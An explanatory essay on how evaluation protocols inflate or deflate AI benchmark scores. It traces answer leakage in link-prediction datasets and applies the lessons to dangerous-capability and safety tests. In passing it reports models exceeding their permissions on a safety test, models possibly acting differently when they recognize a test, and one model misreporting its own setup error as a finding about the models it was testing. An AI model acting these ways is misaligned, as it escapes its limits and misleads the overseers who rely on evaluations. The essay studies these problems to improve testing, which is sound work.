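# How evaluation protocol choices inflate reported AI progress: link prediction and its lessons for dangerous-capability and safety tests

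## Link prediction, ranking scores and dangerous-capability tests

An AI model's score on a test depends on both the model and the evaluation protocol, which is every other choice that affects the score, including the test data, the answers the model may choose among, the grading rule, the number of attempts, the budget and the tools. Two groups can publish different scores for the same model because they used different protocols. Researchers in link prediction, the task of filling in missing facts in a knowledge graph, have documented this unusually thoroughly by correcting each other's tests and publishing how the scores changed. Developers of current AI models make the same kinds of protocol choices when they test whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network.

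### Knowledge graphs and embedding models

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes are entities, such as people, places or films, and each link is labelled with a relation. A fact is written as a triple (head, relation, tail), for instance (Paris, capital of, France). Even the largest graphs have gaps. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, note that over 70% of the people in Freebase, a very large graph of general facts, had no known place of birth, and over 99% had no known ethnicity. Link prediction is the task of inferring missing facts using only those already in the graph. For example, a model must supply the tail in (Paris, capital of, ?) or the head in (?, capital of, France).

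Most link-prediction models represent each entity and each relation as a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them to fit the known facts. A scoring function then takes the three vectors of any triple, true or false, and returns a number for how plausible that triple is.

In 2013, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues proposed a simple scoring function called TransE in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. TransE represents each relation as a vector that, when added to the head vector, should give a point near the tail vector. In a made-up example with two numbers per vector, if Paris is (0.60, 0.80) and "capital of" is (0.35, −0.50), their sum is (0.95, 0.30). Measuring distance as the sum of the differences in each coordinate, France, at (0.96, 0.28), is 0.03 away and Germany, at (0.80, −0.60), is 1.05 away,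 so TransE rates France as the far more plausible tail. The real vectors were longer, with 50 numbers each for the Freebase data.

Training needs false triples as well as true ones. For each true triple the program makes a false one by swapping the head or the tail, never both, for a random entity. It then adjusts the vectors so that the true triple's distance is smaller than the false one's by at least a fixed margin γ. Written out, the program minimizes the sum of

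max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

where h, r and t are the vectors for head, relation and tail, d is the distance, and the primes mark the false triple. Every entity vector keeps a length of 1, because otherwise the program could shrink the sum just by making the vectors longer.

TransE had 0.81 million adjustable numbers on the Freebase data, against 87.8 million for RESCAL, an older method, yet it beat all six rivals that Bordes and colleagues tested it against. Rossi and colleagues recount that within a few years researchers had built dozens of new models following the example of TransE and a few other early works. For nearly all of these models, researchers needed some way to show that the new one was better than the last.

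### How the ranking scores work

Researchers usually evaluate link prediction with a ranking test, which Bordes and colleagues adopted from a 2011 paper that Bordes co-wrote.

1. Take a triple from the test set, which the model has not seen in training, and remove its tail. (Paris, capital of, France) becomes (Paris, capital of, ?).
2. Put every entity in the dataset into the empty place, one after another, and compute the model's score for each resulting triple.
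3. Sort the entities by score, the most plausible first.
4. Find the true answer, France, in the sorted list and record its position. That position is its rank, and rank 1 is perfect.
5. Restore the tail, remove the head, and do the same for Paris.

Bordes and colleagues start with the head, but the order makes no difference. Each test triple yields two ranks. A rank shows how many other entities the model scored above the true one, but not whether the model would classify the triple as true. The rank therefore depends on which entities are in the list. The 2013 paper already gives a second, filtered set of results, for which Bordes and colleagues first removed other answers known to be true.

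Three formulas turn the ranks into a single score. The mean rank is the plain average of all ranks, and lower is better. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1 divided by the rank; it runs from near 0 to 1, and higher is better. Hits@k is the share of test questions whose true answer has a rank of k or less, most often with k set to 1, 3, 5 or 10. Suppose a model answers three questions and the true answers come 1st, 4th and 20th. The mean rank is (1 + 4 + 20) / 3 = 8.33. The MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.433. Two of the three ranks are 10 or less, so Hits@10 is 2/3. Changing one rank at a time brings out how differently the three measures react:

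| Ranks of the true answers | Mean rank | MRR | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 20 | 8.33 | 0.433 | 2/3 |
| 1, 4, 2,000 | 668.33 | 0.417 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1, 20 | 7.33 | 0.683 | 2/3 |

One very bad answer greatly worsens the mean rank but barely changes the MRR, which is why, according to Rossi and colleagues, researchers switched to the MRR. Moving an answer from 4th place to 1st raises the MRR a lot but does not change Hits@10.

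The choice of measure can also change the order of real models. Bordes and colleagues, who reported mean rank and Hits@10 but not MRR, tested a version of TransE that ignores the relation and learns only which entities tend to occur together. On their WordNet data, with filtered ranking, this version had the second-best mean rank, 304 to TransE's 251, but the worst Hits@10 of the seven methods, at 38.2%. An older model called SE had a poor mean rank of 985 but a Hits@10 of 80.5%.

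Averages also hide large differences between types of relation. TransE's Hits@10 on the Freebase data was 47.1% overall. It placed the true tail in the top ten 66.7% of the time for relations in which many heads share one tail, but 19.7% of the time for relations in which one head has many tails. Rossi and colleagues make the related complaint that a few entities appear in a large part of the test triples, so a model can score well by handling those few well and neglecting the rest of the graph.

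The two datasets in these comparisons became the field's standard tests. FB15k comes from Freebase, which at the time held around 1.2 billion triples. Bordes and colleagues kept only entities that also appeared in a database of Wikipedia links and had at least 100 mentions in Freebase, then randomly split the resulting triples into training, validation and test sets. WN18 (called "WN" in the 2013 paper) comes from WordNet, a machine-readable dictionary and thesaurus of English. Its entities are word senses and its relations are lexical. For example, one triple records that a musical score "has part" musical notation.

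| | FB15k | WN18 |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 14,951 | 40,943 |
| Relations | 1,345 | 18 |
| Training triples | 483,142 | 141,442 |
| Validation triples | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Test triples | 59,071 | 5,000 |

A full run on FB15k thus consists of 118,142 questions, each with 14,951 possible answers. Random guessing would put the true answer in the top ten about once in 1,500 tries, so 47.1% looked like a real achievement. But both datasets contain many pairs of relations that mirror each other, such as "has part" and "part of", and these turned out to matter a great deal.

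### Dangerous-capability and safety evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harm, for example in biology or cyber attacks. A safety evaluation tests how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, whether it also refuses harmless ones, and whether it invents facts. A model that can do something dangerous may refuse to do it, which would lower its score on a capability test, so developers often run these tests on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards.

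Developers do most of this testing themselves and publish the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a model's release. Some outside groups build tests, as the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics have done for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Others test the model directly, usually on terms agreed with the developer. The best-known is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with access over ten business days, and stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on it. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run their own tests.

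The results matter because developers' policies name levels of capability and commit the company to safeguards once a model reaches one. In July 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards for that level. The list of tests keeps growing. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has eight under biology and chemistry alone, as well as sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

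Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing novel weapons now requires. A model meets this condition if a well-resourced team using it could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

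Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how the company uses test scores to reach a verdict. The two are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use and Mythos has looser ones for vetted organizations. For each automated biology test, Anthropic sets a score above which it considers a result notable.

| Test | Mark for a notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
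|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, planning how to acquire a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade screening by DNA suppliers | All five criteria met for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | Met for 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of human participants | Exceeded on both parts |
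| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | A standard protein model, applied naively | Exceeded |

The first three tests concern CB-1 and the last two concern CB-2. Mythos 5.1 passed at least the lower mark on every test except DNA screening. Anthropic intends to drop that test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it does not have CB-2 capabilities, although the model passed the marks on both CB-2 tests.

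The reason is that Anthropic considers reaching the marks on the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold, and bases the CB-2 judgment largely on the assessments of people who worked with the model. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. Reviewers described weak original ideas, overoptimistic plans and errors that only a specialist would catch. These ratings are also subject to protocol choices, since the three chemists disagreed so widely that the result depends a good deal on which experts the company asked.

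The verdict affects which safeguards Anthropic uses. For CB-1, Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time, controls who can be exempted from them, pays for reports of ways around them and guards the model's weights against theft. As a precaution, it also put wider restrictions on biology research on Mythos 5.1, without declaring CB-2 crossed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same verdict and the same expanded safeguards.

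How firm the line is remains disputed. In June 2026 Anthropic called the CB-2 decision on the earlier Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than before, and added that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. By then the wording of the threshold had changed. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the system card for a previous model, Mowshowitz objected that CB-2 used to cover significant help to threat actors in general and now covers only replacing world-leading specialists, which is strictly harder to reach. Under the older wording, as Mowshowitz reports it, Mythos 5 as Anthropic describes it would seem to come very close to crossing the threshold.

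Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored higher, but Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold. When teams worked with it for 16 hours, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said the task would have been impossible in that time without it, though no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but asked the company to specify what kind of higher score would have triggered the threshold, and doubted that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

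## What a protocol artifact is and which way it moves a result

A protocol artifact is the part of a score, or of a gap between two scores, that comes from the evaluation protocol rather than the ability the testers want to measure. To find one, a tester holds the model fixed, changes part of the protocol and compares the scores.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. A model plays through a harness, a program that shows it the game state and carries out its moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results for one model with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long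 histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |

The harness also affects how much reasoning effort appears to matter. With the Standard harness, raising effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points and cuts the cost of the run from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needs fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, effort makes almost no difference to the score.

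Subtracting one column from the other measures the effect of the protocol. Calling that effect an artifact takes a further decision, about which protocol better represents the ability in question. If S(M, P) is the score of model M under protocol P, and P* is the reference protocol, the artifact is

A(M, P) = S(M, P) − S(M, P*)

A positive value is undeserved credit and a negative value is missing credit.

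People can disagree about P*. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI defends these settings on the grounds that its own products use them. ARC Prize had wanted a generic harness to make comparisons fair and shortcomings visible.

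The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, even if they differ between companies, so long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. This rule is sensible for a contest between models but would be a poor one for a dangerous-capability test, because an attacker has no reason not to build a harness for the task. The reference protocol for such a test should be closer to the strongest setup a real attacker could build.

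### Noise, fraud and the wrong test

Sampling noise is the variation between runs when the model and the protocol stay the same. It shrinks as the number of questions grows. For a share p of n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). TransE's Hits@10 of 47.1% on the 118,142 questions of FB15k had a standard error of roughly 0.15 points, treating the questions as independent. A score near 50% on a test with 40 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points. Adding questions does not shrink an artifact in the same way, so a score with a very small standard error can still be badly wrong.

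Most artifacts, unlike fraud, arise without anyone knowingly publishing a misleading number. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case from the research group Epoch AI, which gave AI models tasks from its own staff's work. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. The tested models lost credit because of this setup error, but GPT-6 Astra treated the failures as a key finding about their capabilities.

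A test may also accurately measure something other than what its readers care about. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch, graded by hand against the standard for employees. None met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. This gap is not a protocol artifact, because the tasks tested a different ability, doing a research group's work rather than answering benchmark questions. Better grading of the benchmark questions would not have revealed it.

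Two models can tie on an index and still differ on particular kinds of benchmark. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Epoch's work test doesn't settle which of the newer models is better at work in general, either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering.

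One convention of Epoch's work test produces an artifact. In the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing a task once a model can do it lowers the average score and makes it more likely that no model will pass any task.

### Inflation that changes the order

An artifact distorts a comparison between two models only if it affects their scores unequally. The error in the gap between them is A(M₁, P) − A(M₂, P). If a protocol inflates both scores by ten points, the gap is still right, although both scores are wrong. Such an artifact doesn't change which model ranks higher, but it matters a great deal to a company that has to decide whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

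The usual protocol for entity alignment, a task closely related to link prediction, helps every model. In entity alignment, a model matches entities from two knowledge graphs that stand for the same thing. The protocol includes as candidates only the entities that occur in the test pairs, so a smaller test set contains fewer wrong answers. Random guessing has an expected rank of 500.5 among 1,000 candidates and 50.5 among 100. In *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020) scored the same trained model on test sets of different sizes and found that its mean rank grew almost in proportion to the size.

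Two earlier papers enlarged the training set step by step, tested on whatever was left, and concluded from the rising scores that more training data helped. But each step also shrank the test set, leaving fewer candidates, so the scores would have risen even for a model that learned nothing new. The experiments therefore could not show whether the extra data helped. When Berrendorf and colleagues corrected for the number of candidates, they found that it did help the model they tried, with diminishing returns.

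Other artifacts favour some methods over others. Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, compared scores on FB15k with scores on FB15k-237, a version without the mirrored pairs of relations. ComplEx, a later model than TransE, had appeared to perform far better.

| Hits@10 | FB15k | FB15k-237 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 83.2% | 42.3% | 40.9 |
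| TransE | 62.4% | 47.5% | 14.9 |
| ComplEx's lead | 20.8 points | −5.2 points | 26.0 |

Both methods' scores fell, but ComplEx's fell so much more that it went from ahead to behind. This comparison is slightly less controlled than the one for entity alignment because each dataset has its own training triples, so the method stays the same but the trained model changes.

The harness may also have affected the ranking on ARC-AGI-3, but the figures do not establish a reversal. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, far behind the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder compares that 30.2% with the 38.3% OpenAI reported for Sol using a different harness, which would put Sol ahead. But the 38.3% is from the public games, where Sol scored 13.3% even with the official harness.

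Reports of progress over time often change the model and the protocol together. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often human judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, but the newer models also had stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent. If M₁ and P₁ are the old model and protocol, and M₂ and P₂ the new ones, the rise has two parts:

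S(M₂, P₂) − S(M₁, P₁) = [S(M₂, P₂) − S(M₁, P₂)] + [S(M₁, P₂) − S(M₁, P₁)]

The first bracket is the gain from the model and the second is the gain from the scaffolding. Splitting the 13.3 points this way would require one more run, using the old model with the new scaffolding.

### False alarms and false reassurance

The harm an artifact does depends on the kind of test. In the table below, "credit" means credit for a correct answer on an ordinary benchmark, good behaviour on a safety test, or a completed harmful task on a dangerous-capability test.

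| | Ordinary benchmark | Safety test | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved credit | Model looks more able than it is | Model looks safer than it is | False alarm |
| Missing credit | Model looks less able than it is | Model looks less safe than it is | False reassurance |

A harness that discarded the model's reasoning lowered OpenAI's score on a games leaderboard. In a test of cyberattack ability, the same fault could make a dangerous model look safe to release.

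Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. One model has a 20% chance of solving each task per attempt, and a task counts as solved if at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. The model's expected score is then 1 − 0.8ᵏ.

| Attempts per task | Expected score | Safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | No |
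| 2 | 36.0% | No |
| 3 | 48.8% | No |
| 4 | 59.0% | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. (Real tasks vary in difficulty, and a model may fail some of them however often it tries, so a real score would climb more slowly.) Which row is right depends on the attack. Somebody breaking into a computer network can often retry with little effort and see at once whether an attempt worked. If the company's test allows only one attempt while real attackers would make four, the score is 39 points too low and the company releases the model without the safeguards.

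The grading rule can cause the opposite error. Suppose another model actually solves 18 of 40 tasks, or 45%, but the grader also accepts four attempts that crash the target without gaining access. The company reports 22 of 40, or 55%, and adds safeguards that its policy does not require. On a test this small, sampling noise could also move a score across the line. With 4,000 tasks, the noise would be below one percentage point, but the grader would still accept one false success in every ten tasks.

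### From link prediction to safety tests

The case for expecting such faults in dangerous-capability and safety tests has four premises:

1. A score depends on the protocol as well as on the model.
2. The conventions that decide the score are often in the code and not in the published paper.
3. People seldom check a convention that works in their favour.
4. All of this is as true of dangerous-capability and safety tests as it is of link prediction.

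If the premises hold, some published safety results probably contain artifacts that readers cannot see. This argument does not show how large the artifacts are or which way they move the results.

Scores may matter less in safety testing than in link prediction, because people exercise judgement. A program computes link-prediction ranks without anybody looking at the individual answers, whereas the experts behind Anthropic's CB-2 verdict would notice a blank answer or a broken tool. Their judgement protects against crude artifacts, but less well against subtle ones, which can also enter through the hours the experts get or the scale they use. Hand-graded scores also need careful reading. Hong and colleagues warn that a model scoring 65% on their rubric may simply have met the easier items.

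Berrendorf and colleagues examined many link prediction codebases and found several competing ways to compute a rank, which differ in how they treat tied scores. Papers usually did not specify which one they used. Current AI benchmarks can be just as hard to check from outside. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI's latest reviews rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", while four more did not provide enough information for a verdict.

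Link-prediction researchers could correct each other because the data and much of the code were public. Few outsiders can repeat a dangerous-capability test, because developers have reason to keep the questions secret and seldom share a model without its safeguards. This limited access is a reason to expect fewer corrections, but not fewer faults, so a lack of published corrections is weak evidence that the results are sound.

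The premise about favourable conventions has the least support. OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness because a low score puzzled it, and says that low scores had led it to the same fault before. When GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%, the opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the figure without naming the harness. This fits the premise, but it is evidence from one company and one benchmark. Akrami and colleagues are a partial counterexample, because they critically examined the tests that had made their own field look successful.

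Incentives make the direction of error harder to predict. Someone who proposes a link-prediction model wants a high score, so unchecked errors should mostly push scores up. A developer may want a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because a high one brings costly safeguards, so unchecked errors there would tend to hide ability. But developers also advertise dangerous skills. OpenAI's launch post presents a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, as an achievement.

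The preferred result is clearer on safety tests. The same post describes a new test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. It is unclear from the comparison whether Astra also ran without those safeguards. A developer has less reason to look for a fault behind a result of 0% than behind one of 48%, though nothing suggests that the 0% is wrong.

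Current models may recognize a test and behave differently in it than in ordinary use, which link-prediction models cannot do. This difference in behavior would distort the result even if every other part of the protocol were sound.

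## Inverse relations in FB15k and WN18

For most test questions in FB15k and WN18, the training data contained the answer, stored in the opposite direction. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, give an example from WordNet, where a hypernym is a more general term and a hyponym a more specific one. If the test set contains (feline, hyponym, cat) and the training set contains (cat, hypernym, feline), a model only needs to have learned that the two relations are inverses to complete (feline, hyponym, ?).

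Embedding models can represent this easily. In TransE, if h + r is near t, then t − r is near h, so the vector for one relation only has to be the negative of the vector for the other. In the earlier made-up example, "capital of" was (0.35, −0.50), so "has capital" would be (−0.35, 0.50).

A random split then leaves most of the answers in the training set. WN18's training set contains 93.4% of all its triples, so if every triple had a mirror image, about 93.4% of test triples would have theirs in the training set. Akrami and colleagues found that 4,658 of the 5,000 test triples did, or 93.2%, so almost every triple in WN18 must have a mirror image.

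### Why removing relations by name was not enough

Bordes and colleagues knew that Freebase contained reversed relations and removed some of them when they made FB15k. The names of the removed relations began with an exclamation mark. For example, "!/people/person/nationality" is "/people/person/nationality" with head and tail swapped. But Freebase also had inverses with no such marker in their names. It linked the film *A Room with a View* to James Ivory by "film/directed_by", and James Ivory to the film by "director/film".

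According to Akrami and colleagues, new facts were added to Freebase as pairs of reverse triples, and a relation called "reverse_property" recorded which relations were reverses of each other. They compared FB15k with old copies of Freebase, found 99.54% of FB15k's triples in the copy from 5 May 2013, and used the "reverse_property" records in that copy to identify the pairs. Of the 483,142 training triples in FB15k, 338,340 also have their reverse in the training set.

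### A model made of links and frequencies

Toutanova and Chen, in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015), showed how much these pairs help a model predict links. They built a model without embeddings that scores a candidate triple (a, r, b) by summing learned weights for two kinds of feature. Link features record whether the training set connects a and b by some other relation, in either direction. Frequency features capture how often a is a head of r and how often b is a tail of r, so the model can learn that the United States is a common nationality.

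With both kinds of feature, the model reached an MRR of 82.2 out of 100 on FB15k. The paper's version of DistMult, an embedding model that multiplies three vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the products, reached 55.5, though later researchers raised its score by tuning. On WN18, the model reached 93.8 with link features alone, compared with 89.0 for the best earlier result the paper cites.

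Toutanova and Chen then made a cleaned dataset, now known as FB15k-237. In their tests on it, they ranked only candidates of a suitable type, meaning entities that had filled similar roles in training. The last two columns below are therefore the ones to compare.

| MRR, scaled to 100 | FB15k, all candidates | FB15k, suitable types | FB15k-237, suitable types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 77.9 | 79.1 | 6.3 |
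| Frequencies only | 21.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| Links and frequencies | 82.2 | 82.1 | 22.6 |
| DistMult | 55.5 | 63.1 | 25.3 |

The links-only model inevitably fell to 6.3, because the cleaning removed every direct link it could have used. The frequencies-only result is more informative. That model ignores the known entity in the question, so it gives the same ranked list of countries when asked for anyone's nationality, yet DistMult beat it by only 1.8 points on the cleaned data.

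### How Toutanova and Chen built FB15k-237

The cleaning had three steps.

1. Keep only the 401 most frequent relations in FB15k.
2. Compare the entity pairs of every two relations, in the same and in the opposite order. Where at least 97% of the pairs coincide, keep one relation and drop the other. This left 237.
3. Delete from the validation and test sets every triple whose two entities have a direct link in the training set, by any relation.

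The test set shrank from 59,071 triples to 20,466. Deleting test triples whose entities are linked in the training set removes much more than inverses. Akrami and colleagues point out that place of birth and place of death share many entity pairs but mean different things. If someone was born and died in Vienna, and the training set records the place of death, the birthplace cannot be a test question. Toutanova and Chen acknowledge that such links could exist in a realistic setting, but say they excluded them to catch trivial cases that the overlap test had missed.

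The deletion also introduces a new regularity. In FB15k-237, the right answer to a test question is never an entity that the training set already links to the known one. A program could remove all those neighbours from the list of candidates, which would raise the rank of some true answers and lower none. In real use, this would wrongly rule out Vienna as the birthplace of anyone born there who is also known to have died there. The validation set has the same regularity, so tuning on that set could favour a model that exploits it.

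A model is unlikely to learn the trick from the training triples, though, because many pairs there have several links. Such a model would tend to rank neighbours too high, which would hurt its score. This may be why adding link features to the frequency features lowered the score slightly, from 23.5 to 22.6. FB15k-237 could therefore be a little too hard for models that make sensible use of direct links. Toutanova and Chen did not measure either effect.

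### How many answers leaked

Their paper reports the share of test triples whose two entities have any direct link in the training set, in either direction: 80.9% for FB15k and 94.0% for WN18. Dettmers and colleagues misread these figures as the extent of leakage through inverse relations. Akrami, Guo and colleagues (2018) made the same mistake in *Re-evaluating Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, writing that 81% of FB15k's test triples had their inverse in the training set. When the same group counted true reverse triples for the 2020 paper, they found 70.3%.

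Other researchers have counted inverse relations differently. Peng and Zhang (2020), in *LineaRE*, separated them from symmetric relations, which are their own inverses. For example, if "begin" is in a verb group with "start", then "start" is in one with "begin". Ravishankar, Chandrahas and Talukdar (2017), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Networks for Learning Representations of Knowledge Graphs*, treated two relations as inverses only if at least 80% of the training triples with one relation had a reversed counterpart with the other.

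| Source | What counts as leaked | FB15k | WN18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toutanova and Chen | Any direct link, either direction | 80.9% | 94.0% |
| Akrami and colleagues | Reverse triple, including symmetric relations | 70.3% | 93.2% |
| Peng and Zhang | Reversed link by a different relation | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Peng and Zhang | Reversed link by the same relation | 7.3% | 21.7% |
| Ravishankar and colleagues | Reverse triple, 80% threshold | 54.4% | 72.1% |

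The last row is low because of the method used. Its WN18 figure nearly matches Peng and Zhang's figure for inverse relations alone, so it evidently leaves out symmetric relations. The FB15k figure is probably low because of the 80% threshold. Only 81.6% of FB15k's triples are in the training set, so even two perfectly inverse relations would show an overlap of about 82% there, and pairs with few triples could easily fall below 80% by chance.

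### The inverse model and WN18RR

Dettmers and colleagues tested how well a program could predict links using only inverse relations. Their "inverse model" pairs relations in the training set whose triples mirror each other often enough to meet a threshold. The threshold is 0.99 minus the share of triples held out for validation and testing, to allow for mirrored triples that the split has removed. For FB15k, it is 0.806. To answer a question, the model looks for reversed triples outside the test set. If it finds k matches, it ranks them in the top k places in random order. If it finds none, it assigns the true answer a random rank.

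They compared this program with several embedding models, including ConvE, a neural network that they were proposing in the same paper.

| MRR | Inverse model | ConvE |
|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 0.963 | 0.943 |
| FB15k | 0.660 | 0.657 |
| WN18RR | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.010 | 0.325 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

On WN18, the inverse model had the highest MRR. On FB15k, it roughly tied with ConvE, but another model scored higher, at 0.725. Its mean rank on FB15k was much worse than ConvE's, at 2,501 against 51, because it either finds the answer at once or guesses.

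Dettmers and colleagues responded by making WN18RR, a cleaned version of WN18. They kept one relation from each of WN18's seven inverse pairs, which reduced the 18 relations to 11. The three symmetric relations remained because each is its own inverse, so there was no second relation to remove. Akrami and colleagues found that 1,052 of the 3,134 test triples in WN18RR, or 33.6%, still have their reverse in the training set. This explains the inverse model's score of 0.35.

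The leftover triples account for much of the scores on WN18RR that look current. The best embedding models in Akrami and colleagues' own runs ranked the right answer first 42.8% of the time. A simple rule did so 97.85% of the time on the three symmetric relations. If the embedding models did about as well on those relations, they ranked the right answer first on only about 14% or 15% of the remaining questions.

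TransE has the opposite problem with these relations. For h + r to equal t and t + r to equal h, r must be zero, so TransE ranks h itself first, even though h is the entity given in the question. Peng and Zhang measured a Hits@1 of 4.2% for TransE on WN18RR, which rose to 31.3% when they removed the given entity from the candidates.

WN18RR also contains questions that no embedding model can reasonably answer. Rossi and colleagues report that 212 entities in its test set never occur in the training set, which affects about 6.7% of the test facts. Training never adjusts the vectors of these entities, so their positions are arbitrary. These questions lower models' scores, although models also get undeserved credit on a third of the test questions.

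### How far the scores fell

The broadest comparison is the 2020 study by Akrami and colleagues. They wrote a rule that pairs relations with more than 80% overlap and looks up the answer in the paired relation. The rule ranked the true answer first for 71.6% of the questions on FB15k and 96.4% on WN18, while the best embedding models they ran scored 73.8% and 94.6%. On FB15k-237, the rule's score fell to 1.1%, and the embedding models' scores also fell sharply.

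| MRR | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| TuckER (2019) | 0.790 | 0.355 |
| RotatE (2019) | 0.791 | 0.337 |
| ConvE | 0.698 | 0.305 |
| TransE (2013) | 0.391 | 0.288 |
| AMIE, which mines logical rules | 0.797 | 0.308 |

TuckER's MRR was twice TransE's on FB15k, but 0.067 higher once the inverse relations were removed. AMIE's score fell just as far even though it uses no embeddings, so the problem was not limited to embedding models.

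The whole drop cannot be attributed to leakage. Akrami and colleagues also scored a single trained ConvE model separately on FB15k test triples with and without a redundant partner. Its MRR was 0.734 on triples with a partner and 0.454 on those without. This comparison is better controlled because the model and its training data stay the same, although the two groups of triples may differ in other ways. The score of 0.454 is still far above ConvE's 0.305 on FB15k-237. The cleaned dataset has 44% fewer training triples and excludes every linked test pair, and either difference could make it harder.

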